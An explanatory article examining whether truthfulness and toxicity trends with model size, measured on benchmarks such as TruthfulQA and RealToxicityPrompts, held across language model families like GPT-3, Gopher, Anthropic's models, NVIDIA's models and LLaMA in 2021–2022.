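# Whether alignment trends with model size held across model families and training runs, 2021–2022

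## What a size sweep measures and what it leaves fixed

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It works through a passage one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a single character) and gives, at each step, a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of the whole passage is the product of the steps:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

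Training runs billions of tokens through the network and adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, to give a higher probability p to the token that came next. The loss is the average of −log p over all tokens, and lower is better. A model's size is usually measured by its parameter count, which ranges from 13 million to 540 billion in the models relevant here.

Alignment is the extent to which a model behaves as people want it to. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, summarized it as being helpful, honest and harmless. Other researchers in 2021 and 2022 measured narrower things, such as truthfulness, toxic language, social bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe). Many of them took one laboratory's models in several sizes,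 ran the same test on each, and plotted the score against parameter count.

That exercise is a size sweep, and the size trend is the direction and steepness of the resulting line. The models in a sweep form a model family if one group trained them with the same data, recipe and tokenizer (the fixed rule that cuts text into tokens). Most of the sweeps used base models, which are trained only to predict text, with no tuning to follow instructions or please raters.

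### Why a sweep looked like a forecast

Safety researchers worry most about models that nobody has built yet, and a sweep seemed to offer an early look at them. The precedent was the trend in loss. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 in eight sizes partly to test whether loss follows a power law, meaning it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in scale. They found that the known power-law trend with training compute continued for two more orders of magnitude with little or no deviation. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that several participants expected the gains to continue in much larger models.

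If capabilities could be projected this way, perhaps faults could too. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) noted that harmful properties such as toxicity can grow alongside useful ones. A laboratory that sees toxicity rise between 10 million and 10 billion parameters would then have some reason to expect more toxicity at a trillion. Askell and colleagues were more hopeful, since larger models do better at most tasks and they saw no reason why simple alignment tasks should be an exception.

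Inferring behaviour from loss is less reliable than it looks. Loss is an average over a very large body of text, while a truthfulness score may rest on a few hundred questions, and *Predictability and Surprise* itself distinguished smooth general improvement from abrupt changes in specific abilities. Even the scaling laws for loss come from observation and "not from inviolable principles", according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues warned in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that the direction of a trend in small models might not hold in larger ones.

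So far we have discussed extrapolating to bigger models of the same kind. Anyone who applies a result about Anthropic's models to language models in general is also extrapolating to families with different data and tokenizers. People discussed this second step much less, although a sweep of one family gives no direct evidence for it.

### The six families

Most of the evidence comes from six model families: GPT-3, Askell and colleagues' research models at Anthropic, DeepMind's Gopher (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Language Models*), Meta's OPT, BLOOM and Google's PaLM. Meta built OPT to match GPT-3's sizes and performance and to share the results with researchers (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). BLOOM is a multilingual family from BigScience, an open collaboration of hundreds of researchers (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*). *Transformer models* (2023),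 a catalogue of architectures, lists PaLM's data and vocabulary, and *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives its sizes.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Training tokens | Main data sources | Tokenizer vocabulary | Runs listed per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 125M, 350M, 760M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B, 175B | 300B | Filtered Common Crawl (a public web archive) 60%, other web pages 22%, books 16%, Wikipedia 3% | About 50,000 (GPT-2's tokenizer) | One |
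| Anthropic research models | 13M, 42M, 197M, 810M, 2.7B, 13B, 52B (embeddings not counted) | 400B | Filtered Common Crawl 55%, internet books 32%, Python code about 10% | 65,536 (2^16) | One |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 44M, 117M, 417M, 1.4B, 7.1B, 280B | 300B | Web pages 58%, books 27%, news 10%, code 3%, Wikipedia 2% | 32,000 | One |
| OPT (Meta) | 125M, 350M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B, 30B, 66B, 175B | 300B schedule, from a corpus of about 180B | Books, stories and news; part of the Pile (a public text collection); Reddit comments | About 50,000 (GPT-2's tokenizer) | One |
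| BLOOM (BigScience) | 560M, 1.1B, 1.7B, 3B, 7.1B, 176B | 341B (366B for the largest) | 46 natural and 13 programming languages; about 30% English | 250,680 | One |
| PaLM (Google) | 8B, 62B, 540B | 780B | Web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, code, social media; about 22% non-English | About 256,000 | One |

The PaLM language share comes from *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (2024). Wei and colleagues also added a 1B model to their PaLM sweep. It was trained on only 40 billion tokens, about a twentieth as many as the PaLM models, so it differs from them in amount of training data as well as size.

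The last column is probably the most important in the table. No family has a second listed model of the same size with a different seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. The likely reason is cost. Brown and colleagues found that a bug in their filter had left some benchmark text in GPT-3's training data, and wrote that retraining the model was too expensive. Training BLOOM took about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors. A team facing that expense was unlikely to pay for another run just to check whether the scores came out the same.

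Models within a family share the same training text and tokenizer, and usually the same number of training tokens. Rae and colleagues argued that this let them isolate the effect of parameters and training compute on each task. Zhang and colleagues offered their smaller models for the study of "scale alone". That is nearly right, but a few other things change with size. Larger models mostly get lower learning rates and bigger batches. While training OPT-175B, Zhang and colleagues restarted by hand at least 35 times, cut the learning rate when the loss diverged, and briefly tried a different optimizer. BLOOM's largest model used a different number format from the five smaller ones and was trained on 25 billion extra tokens of repeated text. Because such changes affect the largest models, a reader of the plot cannot tell their effects from those of size. Parameter count and training compute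 also often rose together, by a factor of about 4,000 across Anthropic's seven models.

A size sweep within one model family cannot test the effects of anything the family holds fixed. If a trend depends on a particular data mixture or vocabulary, every model in the sweep shares that dependence, so the trend looks just as smooth as it would without it.

### What goes into a score

A simple model helps to keep the possible causes of disagreement apart:

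**score = family level + family slope × log(size) + run noise + checkpoint noise + test-item noise**

Family level is the height of the whole line when score is plotted against the base-10 logarithm of parameter count. Zhang and colleagues noticed that PaLM generally outscored other models of equal parameter count, and guessed that better and more varied training data was the cause. This difference in level doesn't determine the slope. Family slope, which a sweep is meant to measure, is the change in score for each tenfold increase in parameters.

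Run noise is the difference between one training run's score and the average score of all the runs the same recipe could have produced with other seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the data. Checkpoint noise is additional variation within a single run. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, and a copy saved slightly earlier might score a little differently.

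Test-item noise comes from using a limited set of questions, and is the easiest of the three to estimate. For a model that is right half the time, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points on 56 questions and 1.6 points on 1,000. Zhang and colleagues saw erratic size trends in both GPT-3 and OPT on one benchmark with 56 examples and another with 104, and attributed them to the small test sets. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest McKenzie and colleagues ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse, required at least 300 examples and recommended about 1,000. Since every model in a sweep usually answers the same questions, some of this error shifts all the points together and doesn't change the slope.

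The straight line in log(size) is a convenience. Loss has a well-documented regular relation to scale, but no comparable law covers a toxicity rate.

Now take a sweep with one run per size. Suppose a small model scores 40 and a model ten times larger scores 36. Perhaps the slope is −4 and neither run was unusual. Or perhaps the slope is zero and the larger run happened to land four points low. Both accounts fit the two numbers perfectly. More sizes do not remove the ambiguity. Write x for log(size), a for the level, b for the slope and u for run noise, and leave the other noise aside:

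yᵢ = a + b·xᵢ + uᵢ

Adding any number d to the slope b and subtracting d·xᵢ from each run noise term uᵢ leaves every predicted score unchanged, so the scores alone are not enough to separate the slope from the run noise.

Statisticians get round this by assuming that run noise is random and unrelated to size. A fitted slope then has a standard error of

σ / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where σ is the typical size of the run noise and x̄ is the average of the x values. Say, purely for illustration, that σ is 2 points. The six Gopher models, which span almost four orders of magnitude, give a standard error of about 0.65 points per tenfold increase. The three PaLM models span less than two orders and give about 1.5. A true slope of one point per tenfold would be hard to establish in Gopher and hopeless in PaLM.

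σ is hard to estimate from a size sweep alone. The scatter of the points around the line gives an estimate only if we assume the true trend is straight, because a real bend and an odd run look the same. A second run at the same size gives a much more direct estimate. If the test and the stage of training are also the same, any gap between the two scores must come from differences between the runs.

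### Held, absent, reversed

Suppose one family shows a trend and someone runs the same test on a second family. The trend *held* if the second family's score moves in the same direction by more than noise could easily produce. It is *absent* if the score shows no clear direction, and *reversed* if the direction is clearly the opposite. "Absent" can mean either a precisely measured flat line or a sweep too noisy to show anything. The number of sizes and test questions usually gives a fair idea of which it is.

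These verdicts concern only the direction of the trend, which is the least demanding kind of agreement. If three model sizes score 40, 36 and 32 in one family and 40, 39 and 38 in another, the trend held, though it is four times as steep in the first. A third family that scores 40, 32 and 38 also agrees on direction, because its fitted line slopes down. But its scores fall and then rise, so someone who extended the line to a larger model would probably get the sign of the next change wrong.

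The shapes of the trends are hard to compare because the points are sparse. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that with only five models across many orders of magnitude, a smooth but rapid rise can look like a sudden jump. The families in the table have large gaps among their largest models, where gaps matter most. Gopher has nothing between 7.1B and 280B, a factor of 39, and BLOOM's largest model is 25 times the size of its next largest. OPT has the best coverage in that range, with models at 30B and 66B. Gopher's 280B run also accounts for more than half of the sum under the square root above, so the fitted slope depends heavily on that one model.

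The steepness of a trend also depends on how parameters are counted, which differs between families. Anthropic left out the embeddings, the table that holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, while BLOOM's published sizes include them. In the smallest BLOOM model, this table holds 1,024 numbers for each of 250,680 tokens and makes up about 46% of the parameters, compared with 2% in the largest. Leaving out the embeddings reduces the smallest model from 559 million parameters to about 302 million, and the same scores then give a slope about 9% shallower from the smallest model to the largest.

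## Truthfulness: a decline in four families and a rise in Gopher

The best-known alignment trend of 2021 came from *TruthfulQA*, in which Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested four model families and found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. They called this inverse scaling, meaning behaviour that gets worse as models grow. Later that year Rae and colleagues tested the Gopher models on the same questions and found that accuracy rose with size.

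### The questions and the two tasks

TruthfulQA consists of 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Some people get each question wrong because of a popular misconception, for example about what happens if you smash a mirror. Human writing repeats these misconceptions, so a model trained to predict human writing should give them a high probability. Lin and colleagues called false answers learned this way imitative falsehoods. Larger models predict text better, so they should produce more of these falsehoods.

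In the generation task, the model writes an answer after a prompt of six ordinary trivia questions with answers. Raters who did not know which model had written an answer gave it one of 13 labels, each with a fixed score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as truthful. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" gets full marks. A separate rating covers whether the answer is informative. One human participant with internet access gave truthful answers to 94% of a sample of 250 questions.

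In the multiple-choice task, researchers compute the probability that the model assigns to each of several reference answers, some true and some false, instead of having it write an answer. The original score was the true answers' share of the total probability. Several later sweeps used a variant called MC1, in which only one answer is true and the model is right if it assigns that answer the highest probability. Random guessing scores 22.6% on MC1.

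### The four families of 2021

The generation results below run from the smallest model in each family to the largest.

| Family | Sizes | True (%) | Informative (%) | True and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B, 175B | 37.0, 31.9, 23.6, 20.4 | 72.7, 86.3, 95.5, 97.6 | 14.2, 19.3, 19.3, 18.2 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6B | 43.6, 37.9, 40.0, 26.8 | 54.3, 74.5, 78.9, 90.0 | 10.3, 16.2, 21.9, 18.2 |
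| GPT-2 | 117M, 1.5B | 35.4, 29.3 | 68.8, 89.8 | 12.4, 20.8 |
| UnifiedQA | 60M, 220M, 770M, 2.8B | 58.0, 56.9, 49.7, 54.0 | 49.2, 51.2, 62.3, 64.5 | 8.0, 8.6, 12.2, 19.1 |

In all four families, the largest model gave fewer true answers than the smallest, but only GPT-3 declined at each of several increases in size. GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, was tested at only two sizes, too few to show whether its decline was steady.

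The score of GPT-Neo/J, an open imitation of GPT-3 trained on the Pile, rose by about two points between 1.3B and 2.7B and then dropped by 13 at 6B. The three smaller models are GPT-Neo, while the 6B model is GPT-J, which Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki built with different software. Strictly, then, this is not one family, and most of the decline occurs between GPT-Neo and GPT-J. Across the GPT-Neo models alone, the score fell from 43.6% to 40.0%.

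Of the four families, UnifiedQA gives the weakest evidence of a decline. Its models are versions of T5, which differs in design from the other families, and they were tuned on question-answering datasets, so they are not base models. The score fell as size increased to 770M parameters, then regained more than half of the loss at larger sizes. On the raters' original 0-to-1 scale, before the 0.5 cutoff was applied, the average fell only slightly, from 0.408 to 0.386.

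In every family, though, the share of answers that were both true and informative was higher in the largest model than in the smallest, as the last two columns of the table show. GPT-3 350M gave true answers 37.0% of the time, but only 14.2% of its answers were both true and informative, and the other 22.8% were true but uninformative. On the mirror question, for example, a 350M model answered that you smash a mirror, while the 175B model answered that you get seven years of bad luck. At 175B the share of true but uninformative answers was down to 2.2%, which more than accounts for the fall in overall truthfulness.

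The decline should not be dismissed as an artefact, because informative but false answers, which could mislead someone, rose from 58.5% of GPT-3's output at the smallest size to 79.4% at the largest. Lin and colleagues also found that larger models did worse on the multiple-choice task, which gives no credit for evasion. On that task, GPT-J 6B scored 12% below GPT-Neo 125M, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

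Two experiments support imitation as the cause. In the first, the team changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia, such as asking where chocolate chip cookies originated instead of fortune cookies. Truthfulness on these control questions rose with model size in every family. In the second, the team paraphrased the original questions, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than the smaller ones, so odd wording is unlikely to explain the decline. McKenzie and colleagues later classed the result as "unwanted imitation" in their list of causes of inverse scaling.

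### The same GPT-3 models with another prompt

The choice of prompt affected truthfulness more than model size did. GPT-3 175B gave 58.1% true answers with a prompt that told it to avoid common myths, and 12.5% with one written in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. That difference is about 46 points, compared with 17 points between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models with the standard prompt.

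Lin and colleagues varied the prompt only at 175B, while OpenAI varied it at three model sizes in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI used a GPT-3 model tuned to label answers true or false instead of human raters. In the original tests, the model's labels matched human labels on roughly nine answers in ten.

| GPT-3, generation task | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
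|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia prompt: true (%) | 31.2 | 22.0 | 28.4 |
| Careful-answer instruction: true (%) | 34.0 | 41.4 | 57.0 |
| Careful-answer instruction: true and informative (%) | 21.2 | 21.2 | 22.6 |

The trend in GPT-3 reversed with the instruction to research each answer, avoid myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless certain. The bottom row suggests this happened because the larger models mostly got better at declining to answer, and hardly any better at giving true and useful answers.

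The first row uses the standard kind of prompt, but its scores fall and then rise with model size, whereas those in the original sweep fell throughout. The drop from 6B to 175B therefore did not recur when the same family was tested again. In the original study, the automated judge gave the 175B model 20.6%, about eight points lower than the score in this row. Perhaps OpenAI tested a slightly different copy of the model, or the prompts or judges differed in some detail.

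### Gopher's rise and what the ablation tests

Rae and colleagues used MC1. Unlike the original format, their usual multiple-choice format opens with a line describing a knowledgeable AI and labels the answer options with letters, so that the model only has to predict a letter. To test whether the format had caused the rise, they ran an ablation, which removes or changes one part of the setup at a time, on three model sizes.

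| Set-up (MC1 accuracy, %) | 1.4B | 7.1B | 280B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trivia prompt, options not shown | 22.5 | 25.3 | 27.3 |
| DeepMind's prompt, options not shown | 20.4 | 21.5 | 25.3 |
| DeepMind's prompt, options shown | 21.7 | 23.0 | 29.5 |
| Options shown, plus ten solved examples | 22.0 | 22.9 | 43.7 |

Accuracy rises with size in all four rows. From 1.4B to 280B, it rises by about 2 points per tenfold increase in parameters with the original prompt and by about 9 with ten solved examples. The 1.4B model never beats guessing. With the original prompt, even the 280B model beats guessing by less than five points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. In the last row, 20.8 of the 21.7 points gained fall in the wide gap between 7.1B and 280B.

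Rae and colleagues offered three explanations for the contrast with the earlier families:

- Gopher's training data is more representative, which lets the benefits of scale show. They guessed that other families would also improve if they grew further.
- GPT-3 175B did badly because the benchmark's writers had used that very model to select questions.
- Showing the answer options changes the trend.

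The ablation tests only the third. The score still rises with the original prompt and the options hidden, so the format cannot be the whole explanation. Showing the options does make the trend steeper, adding 1.3 points at 1.4B and 4.2 points at 280B, probably because matching a letter to an answer is a skill in itself. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) tested Chinchilla, a later DeepMind family, on a general-knowledge exam. The 7B model did better than chance only when the researchers scored the text of the answers, while the 70B model could answer by letter.

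The original study provides some evidence on the second explanation. Lin and colleagues discarded many questions that GPT-3 175B consistently got right, but they did not screen 380 of the questions this way. On those 380, GPT-3's average truth score still fell from 0.378 at 350M to 0.284 at 175B, with a small rise after 6.7B. So the screening may account for the last step of GPT-3's decline, but probably not for the rest.

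The remaining possible explanation is the training data. The ablation does not test this, because every Gopher model used the same data. Leaked test questions are an unlikely cause, because DeepMind assembled the data about a year before the benchmark appeared.

### Anthropic's models, with and without tuning

Askell and colleagues ran MC1 on base and context-distilled versions of Anthropic's models, from 13M to 52B parameters. For context distillation, the researchers wrote a long prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They recorded the probabilities that the 52B model gave to other text that followed this prompt, then tuned models of every size to give those probabilities without the prompt.

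The base models showed the same decline as GPT-3, as Lin and colleagues noted in a later version of their paper, but the distilled models' accuracy rose again at the largest sizes. Askell and colleagues described the improvement as slight. They also found that putting TruthfulQA examples in the prompt helped far more, and took this as a sign that the benchmark's problem "is not a difficult alignment challenge on its own". They had first published numbers from a non-standard version of the task by mistake, and corrected them after Lin's team pointed out the error.

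This is the cleanest comparison available, since both versions have the same architecture, training data and test. A modest amount of tuning reversed the trend. Truthfulness also rose with size in OpenAI's tuned models. With the trivia prompt, one version tuned on human preferences gave 54.6%, 58.6% and 75.5% true answers at 1.3B, 6B and 175B, and nearly all of those answers were also informative. In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI gave GPT-3 a web browser and tuned it on human feedback, and the share of answers that were both true and informative again rose with size.

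Truthfulness on the multiple-choice task still improved only slowly with model size. Lin and colleagues extended the trend line for OpenAI's tuned models to 10²⁰ parameters and got a score of only 48%, though they had little confidence in an extrapolation from three points.

### Chinchilla, LLaMA and the families without a sweep

Chinchilla's TruthfulQA result comes from a single 70B model, so it cannot show a size trend by itself. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same computing budget as Gopher but on four times as much data, drawn from the same sources in slightly different proportions. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla scored 43.6% with no solved examples, 58.5% with five and 66.7% with ten. Gopher, which is four times larger, scored 29.5% with none and 43.7% with ten. The comparison shows that a smaller base model can outscore a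 larger one by 14 points or more. The paper attributed the gain to better modelling of the training data, which should have lowered scores according to the imitation argument.

Meta's LLaMA, a successor to OPT, does have a sweep. It appeared in early 2023, just after the period when most of these trends were published. *LLaMA* (2023) used the generation task with a trivia-style prompt and the automated judge:

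| LLaMA, generation task | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (%) | 33 | 47 | 52 | 57 |
| True and informative (%) | 29 | 41 | 48 | 53 |

This reversal is much clearer than Gopher's. Truthfulness rose by 24 points while model size increased less than tenfold, and evasive answers do not explain the gain, because the second row rises just as fast. The LLaMA team neither instructed the models to answer carefully nor tuned them to act as assistants. Leaked questions are a greater concern than with Gopher, since LLaMA came out after the benchmark. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which used LLaMA to test a method for making models more truthful, considered a leak unlikely and cited the family's poor baseline scores.

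This section draws no conclusion about PaLM, OPT or BLOOM because they lack a comparison across model sizes on this benchmark. Wei and colleagues tested PaLM at four sizes, but on eleven other tasks. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) compared 30 models under common conditions, including OPT-175B, but did not test all nine OPT sizes.

### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use TruthfulQA, mostly to compare tuned models or to test methods for making them more truthful, as *TruthFlow* (2025) does. *CHAIR* (2025) reports MC1 baselines of 41% for a tuned 8B Llama 3 model and 48% for a tuned 7B Mistral model, both well above Gopher's score at 280B without examples. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports accuracies of 59% to 67% for five models, including DeepSeek-v3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using its own scoring system. Those five models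 are well behind the best of late 2026. None of these comparisons tests base models across a range of sizes.

Later papers still cite the 2021 finding. *TriEval* (2026) cautiously states that bigger models don't automatically become more truthful, which fits everything above. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) gives the key finding as "larger models are less truthful", which was a fair summary of four families in 2021 but is false of LLaMA and, on multiple choice, of Gopher.

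### How many families showed the decline

The count below treats GPT-3 as the family where the decline first appeared and compares the others with it. It uses the standard trivia prompt where a family has results for several prompts, and excludes the distilled Anthropic models and OpenAI's tuned ones.

| Task | Held | Absent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 3: GPT-Neo/J, GPT-2, UnifiedQA | 0 | 1: LLaMA |
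| Multiple choice | 4: GPT-Neo/J, GPT-2, UnifiedQA, Anthropic's base models | 0 | 1: Gopher |

A stricter reader could move UnifiedQA to "absent" in the generation row. The three families that appear in both rows come from a single study, so Anthropic's is the only decline that a separate team found in a separate family. The Gopher and LLaMA reversals were each measured on only one task, multiple choice for Gopher and generation for LLaMA.

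## Toxicity and social bias: trends that depend on the family and the measure

In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic, DeepMind and NVIDIA each ran nearly the same toxicity test on their own model families. Toxicity rose steadily with size in Anthropic's models, rose only under some conditions in DeepMind's, and barely changed in NVIDIA's. Differences between the models probably explain some of this variation. But the teams also summarized their samples differently, which can create or hide a trend.

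### How researchers measure toxicity

Most of these tests use RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Samuel Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. It contains about 100,000 sentences from English web pages, each cut into a prompt and an ending. Researchers give the model only the prompt and usually have it write 25 continuations. An automatic classifier then scores each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1.

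The usual classifier is the Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. A score of 0.5 or more normally counts as toxic. Under the original scoring, about 22,000 of the prompts were toxic and 77,000 were not.

Researchers have several ways to turn all these scores into one number per model:

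- **Average toxicity** is the mean score of all continuations.
- **Toxic fraction** is the share of all continuations that score 0.5 or more.
- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over the prompts.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

The average and the toxic fraction describe ordinary output, while the maximum and the probability describe the worst of 25 attempts. These can behave very differently. Suppose a model writes something toxic with probability q each time, whatever the prompt. Its toxicity probability is then

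1 − (1 − q)²⁵

which is 72% when q is 5%, 93% when q is 10%, and 99.6% when q is 20%. So a model could double its toxic output, from 10% to 20% of continuations, and its toxicity probability would rise by less than seven points.

### Three sweeps of nearly the same test

Askell and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, half of them toxic, and continuations of up to 20 tokens. Average toxicity rose with every increase in size from 13M to 52B parameters, for toxic and non-toxic prompts alike. The researchers scored toxicity with an open-source classifier instead of the Perspective API, but their scores agreed fairly well on the prompts themselves (correlation of 0.83).

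Most continuations had toxicity scores near the bottom of the scale, and a smaller group had scores near the top. As the models grew, a larger share of continuations fell in the high group and a smaller share in the low one. The larger models therefore produced plainly toxic text more often, rather than slightly more toxic text across the board.

*Predictability and Surprise* reported the same smooth rise, using a regression that controlled for whether the prompt was toxic. It tested the same Anthropic models, so it doesn't count as a second family. But it said that DeepMind had seen "a very similar toxicity trend" in Gopher, which is a second family, and that this suggested a general phenomenon.

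The resemblance is only partial. Rae and colleagues generated continuations of up to 100 tokens for about 10,000 of the prompts and scored them with the Perspective API. Larger Gopher models responded to toxic prompts with more toxic text, but the effect levelled off near 7.1B parameters. They attributed the increase to larger models being better at responding like for like. In one example, the prompt calls a politician a racist and a sexist. The 44M model drifts into a muddled news story (score 0.10), whereas the 1.4B model continues with similar accusations (0.59).

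Without a prompt, the Gopher models' average toxicity hardly changed with size. It was 0.079 at 44M and 0.075 at 280B, and every model scored below the training text's average of 0.098. Anthropic's models became more toxic with size even after non-toxic prompts, so a better ability to match the tone of the prompt can't easily explain the results in both families.

The toxicity probability gives yet another picture of Gopher:

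| Gopher, toxicity probability (%) | 44M | 117M | 417M | 1.4B | 7.1B | 280B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 85 | 88 | 90 | 91 | 87 | 89 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 37 | 41 | 44 | 44 | 36 | 38 |
| No prompt | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 13 | 15 |

Rae and colleagues saw no clear trend in toxicity with model size when they used prompts, and a decrease when they didn't. Across the four smallest models, toxicity rises in both prompted rows. All three rows then drop by four to eight points between 1.4B and 7.1B, which is too much to be explained by the choice of prompts. But DeepMind also stored the parameters of the two largest models in a less precise number format, and trained the 7.1B model with batches eight times as large as those of the 1.4B. Neither change has an obvious connection with toxicity, but neither can be ruled out as a cause from this sweep.

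NVIDIA's results change least with model size. *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) tested five models from 126M to 530B parameters, all trained on the same English corpus. It used the full set of prompts and continuations of up to 20 tokens. The last row below shows the models after extra training to reduce toxicity.

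| NVIDIA's models, toxicity probability (%) | 126M | 357M | 1.3B | 8.3B | 530B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 88 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 48 | 49 | 51 | 50 | 51 |
| All prompts | 57 | 58 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| All prompts, after detoxification | 30 | 36 | 37 | 38 | 43 |

The three points gained on non-toxic prompts are probably more than noise from the choice of prompts, given how many there are, but they amount to less than one point per tenfold increase in parameters. Over the same range of model sizes, average accuracy on nine ordinary language tasks rose from 46.7% to 64.6%, so the larger models were more capable.

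Wang and colleagues had people judge continuations from 19 models, including the detoxified ones, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the classifier's. The raters also found the base models about equally toxic at every size. This agreement is reassuring because automatic classifiers have known faults, such as giving higher scores to text that merely mentions a minority group.

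Wang and colleagues concluded that toxicity comes from the training data and not from model size. The conclusion about size is a fair reading of their results, but the conclusion about training data needs other evidence because all five models had the same training data.

### Does the measure explain the disagreement?

The Anthropic team reported average toxicity, while the NVIDIA team reported the maximum and the probability. There is some evidence that this difference in measures contributed to their disagreement. When Askell and colleagues at Anthropic computed the maximum and the probability for their own models, neither changed smoothly with size, and both had large standard deviations. They attributed this to taking a maximum or applying a cutoff before averaging.

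The formula above also shows that these measures can understate changes in toxicity near the top of the scale. If every toxic prompt had the same q, Gopher's six-point rise from 85% at 44M to 91% at 1.4B would correspond to a rise in q from 7.3% to 9.2%, or about a quarter more toxic text. This is only a rough guide, because real prompts vary a great deal in how much toxicity they provoke.

The choice of measure can't fully explain the differing trends, though. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) reported that, after toxic prompts, the toxic fraction was 9.6% for NVIDIA's 7B model and slightly lower for the 530B model from the same line. NVIDIA's trend therefore looks flat on ordinary output as well, although this comparison covers only two sizes.

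### Instructions and tuning pushed the trend in opposite directions

Askell and colleagues also tested models given their long prompt of helpful conversations, and models tuned to behave as though the prompt were present. Both methods reduced toxicity. For toxic prompts, the reduction grew with model size and became large at around 12B parameters. With the conversations in the prompt, toxicity appeared to fall as the models grew, whereas it rose in the base models.

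Part of this effect may come from the wording of the test. To fit it into a conversation, the researchers wrote a request from the user to complete the sentence with something non-toxic. Larger models are generally better at following such requests, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the helpful character and how much from the request. Unless prevented, the models also went on to write the imaginary user's thanks. The researchers had to stop this because the polite text lowered the toxicity scores by more than the interventions did.

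In the NVIDIA experiment, by contrast, larger models were harder to improve. Wang and colleagues had each model generate a large amount of text, then trained it further on the least toxic half. Toxicity probability fell by 27 percentage points at 126M parameters but by only 16 at 530B. The base models had shown no notable trend with size, but after this training, toxicity probability clearly increased with size, from 30% at 126M to 43% at 530B.

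Wang and colleagues thought the largest model needed more training. Doubling its data lowered its score to 41%. Running through the original data more times lowered it to 39% but considerably reduced the model's general ability. Both scores are still well above the smallest model's 30%.

How toxicity in "aligned" models changes with size therefore depends on the alignment method. A request in the prompt worked better on large models, while a fixed amount of extra training worked better on small ones. Comparisons of base-model trends between families have to keep these cases apart.

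### Later tests on GPT-3, LLaMA, Pythia and others

HELM covered four GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold, from smallest to largest, as ada, babbage, curie and davinci. The toxic fraction after toxic prompts was 8.8% for ada and 8.6% for babbage. In HELM's ranking, curie is just above these and davinci is at about 10.5%. This rise is weaker evidence than the sweeps by Anthropic and DeepMind, because nearly all of it comes from the largest model and HELM used only five continuations per prompt.

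HELM also included two OPT models, and the 175B model ranked as less toxic than the 66B by a small margin. The larger model has less than three times as many parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about any trend with size.

The LLaMA team found that toxicity increased with size in its own models. DeepMind had compared models from different families and found that larger models were not necessarily more toxic, so the LLaMA team suggested that the relation might hold only within a family. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, using new prompts in 17 languages that averaged about 400 tokens each. RealToxicityPrompts uses single sentences, so the new prompts give a model far more toxic text to imitate.

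Across all the base models tested, the correlation between parameter count and toxicity was 0.015, which is practically zero. Within Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI built for controlled experiments, with the same training data at every size, average toxicity on English prompts rose with size up to about 2.8B parameters and then levelled off. The difference between the 70M model and the models of 1B or more was at least 0.3 standard deviations, while the difference between 2.8B and 12B was at most 0.1.

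This fits a model in which each family has its own baseline score and its own slope with size. If families start from very different levels, pooling them can hide a slope that most of them share. Jain and colleagues suggested that toxic text is rare enough in the training data that only models above about 1B parameters learn to reproduce it well. That would explain a rise followed by a plateau, but NVIDIA's 126M model is evidence against it, because that model was already about as toxic as the 530B one.

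Pythia and Gopher may also plateau at more similar sizes than the reported 2.8B and 7.1B. Gopher has no model between 1.4B and 7.1B, so its results would look the same whether the trend levelled off at 2.8B or "near 7.1B". Anthropic's family does seem to differ, because toxicity kept rising through its models at 2.7B, 13B and 52B.

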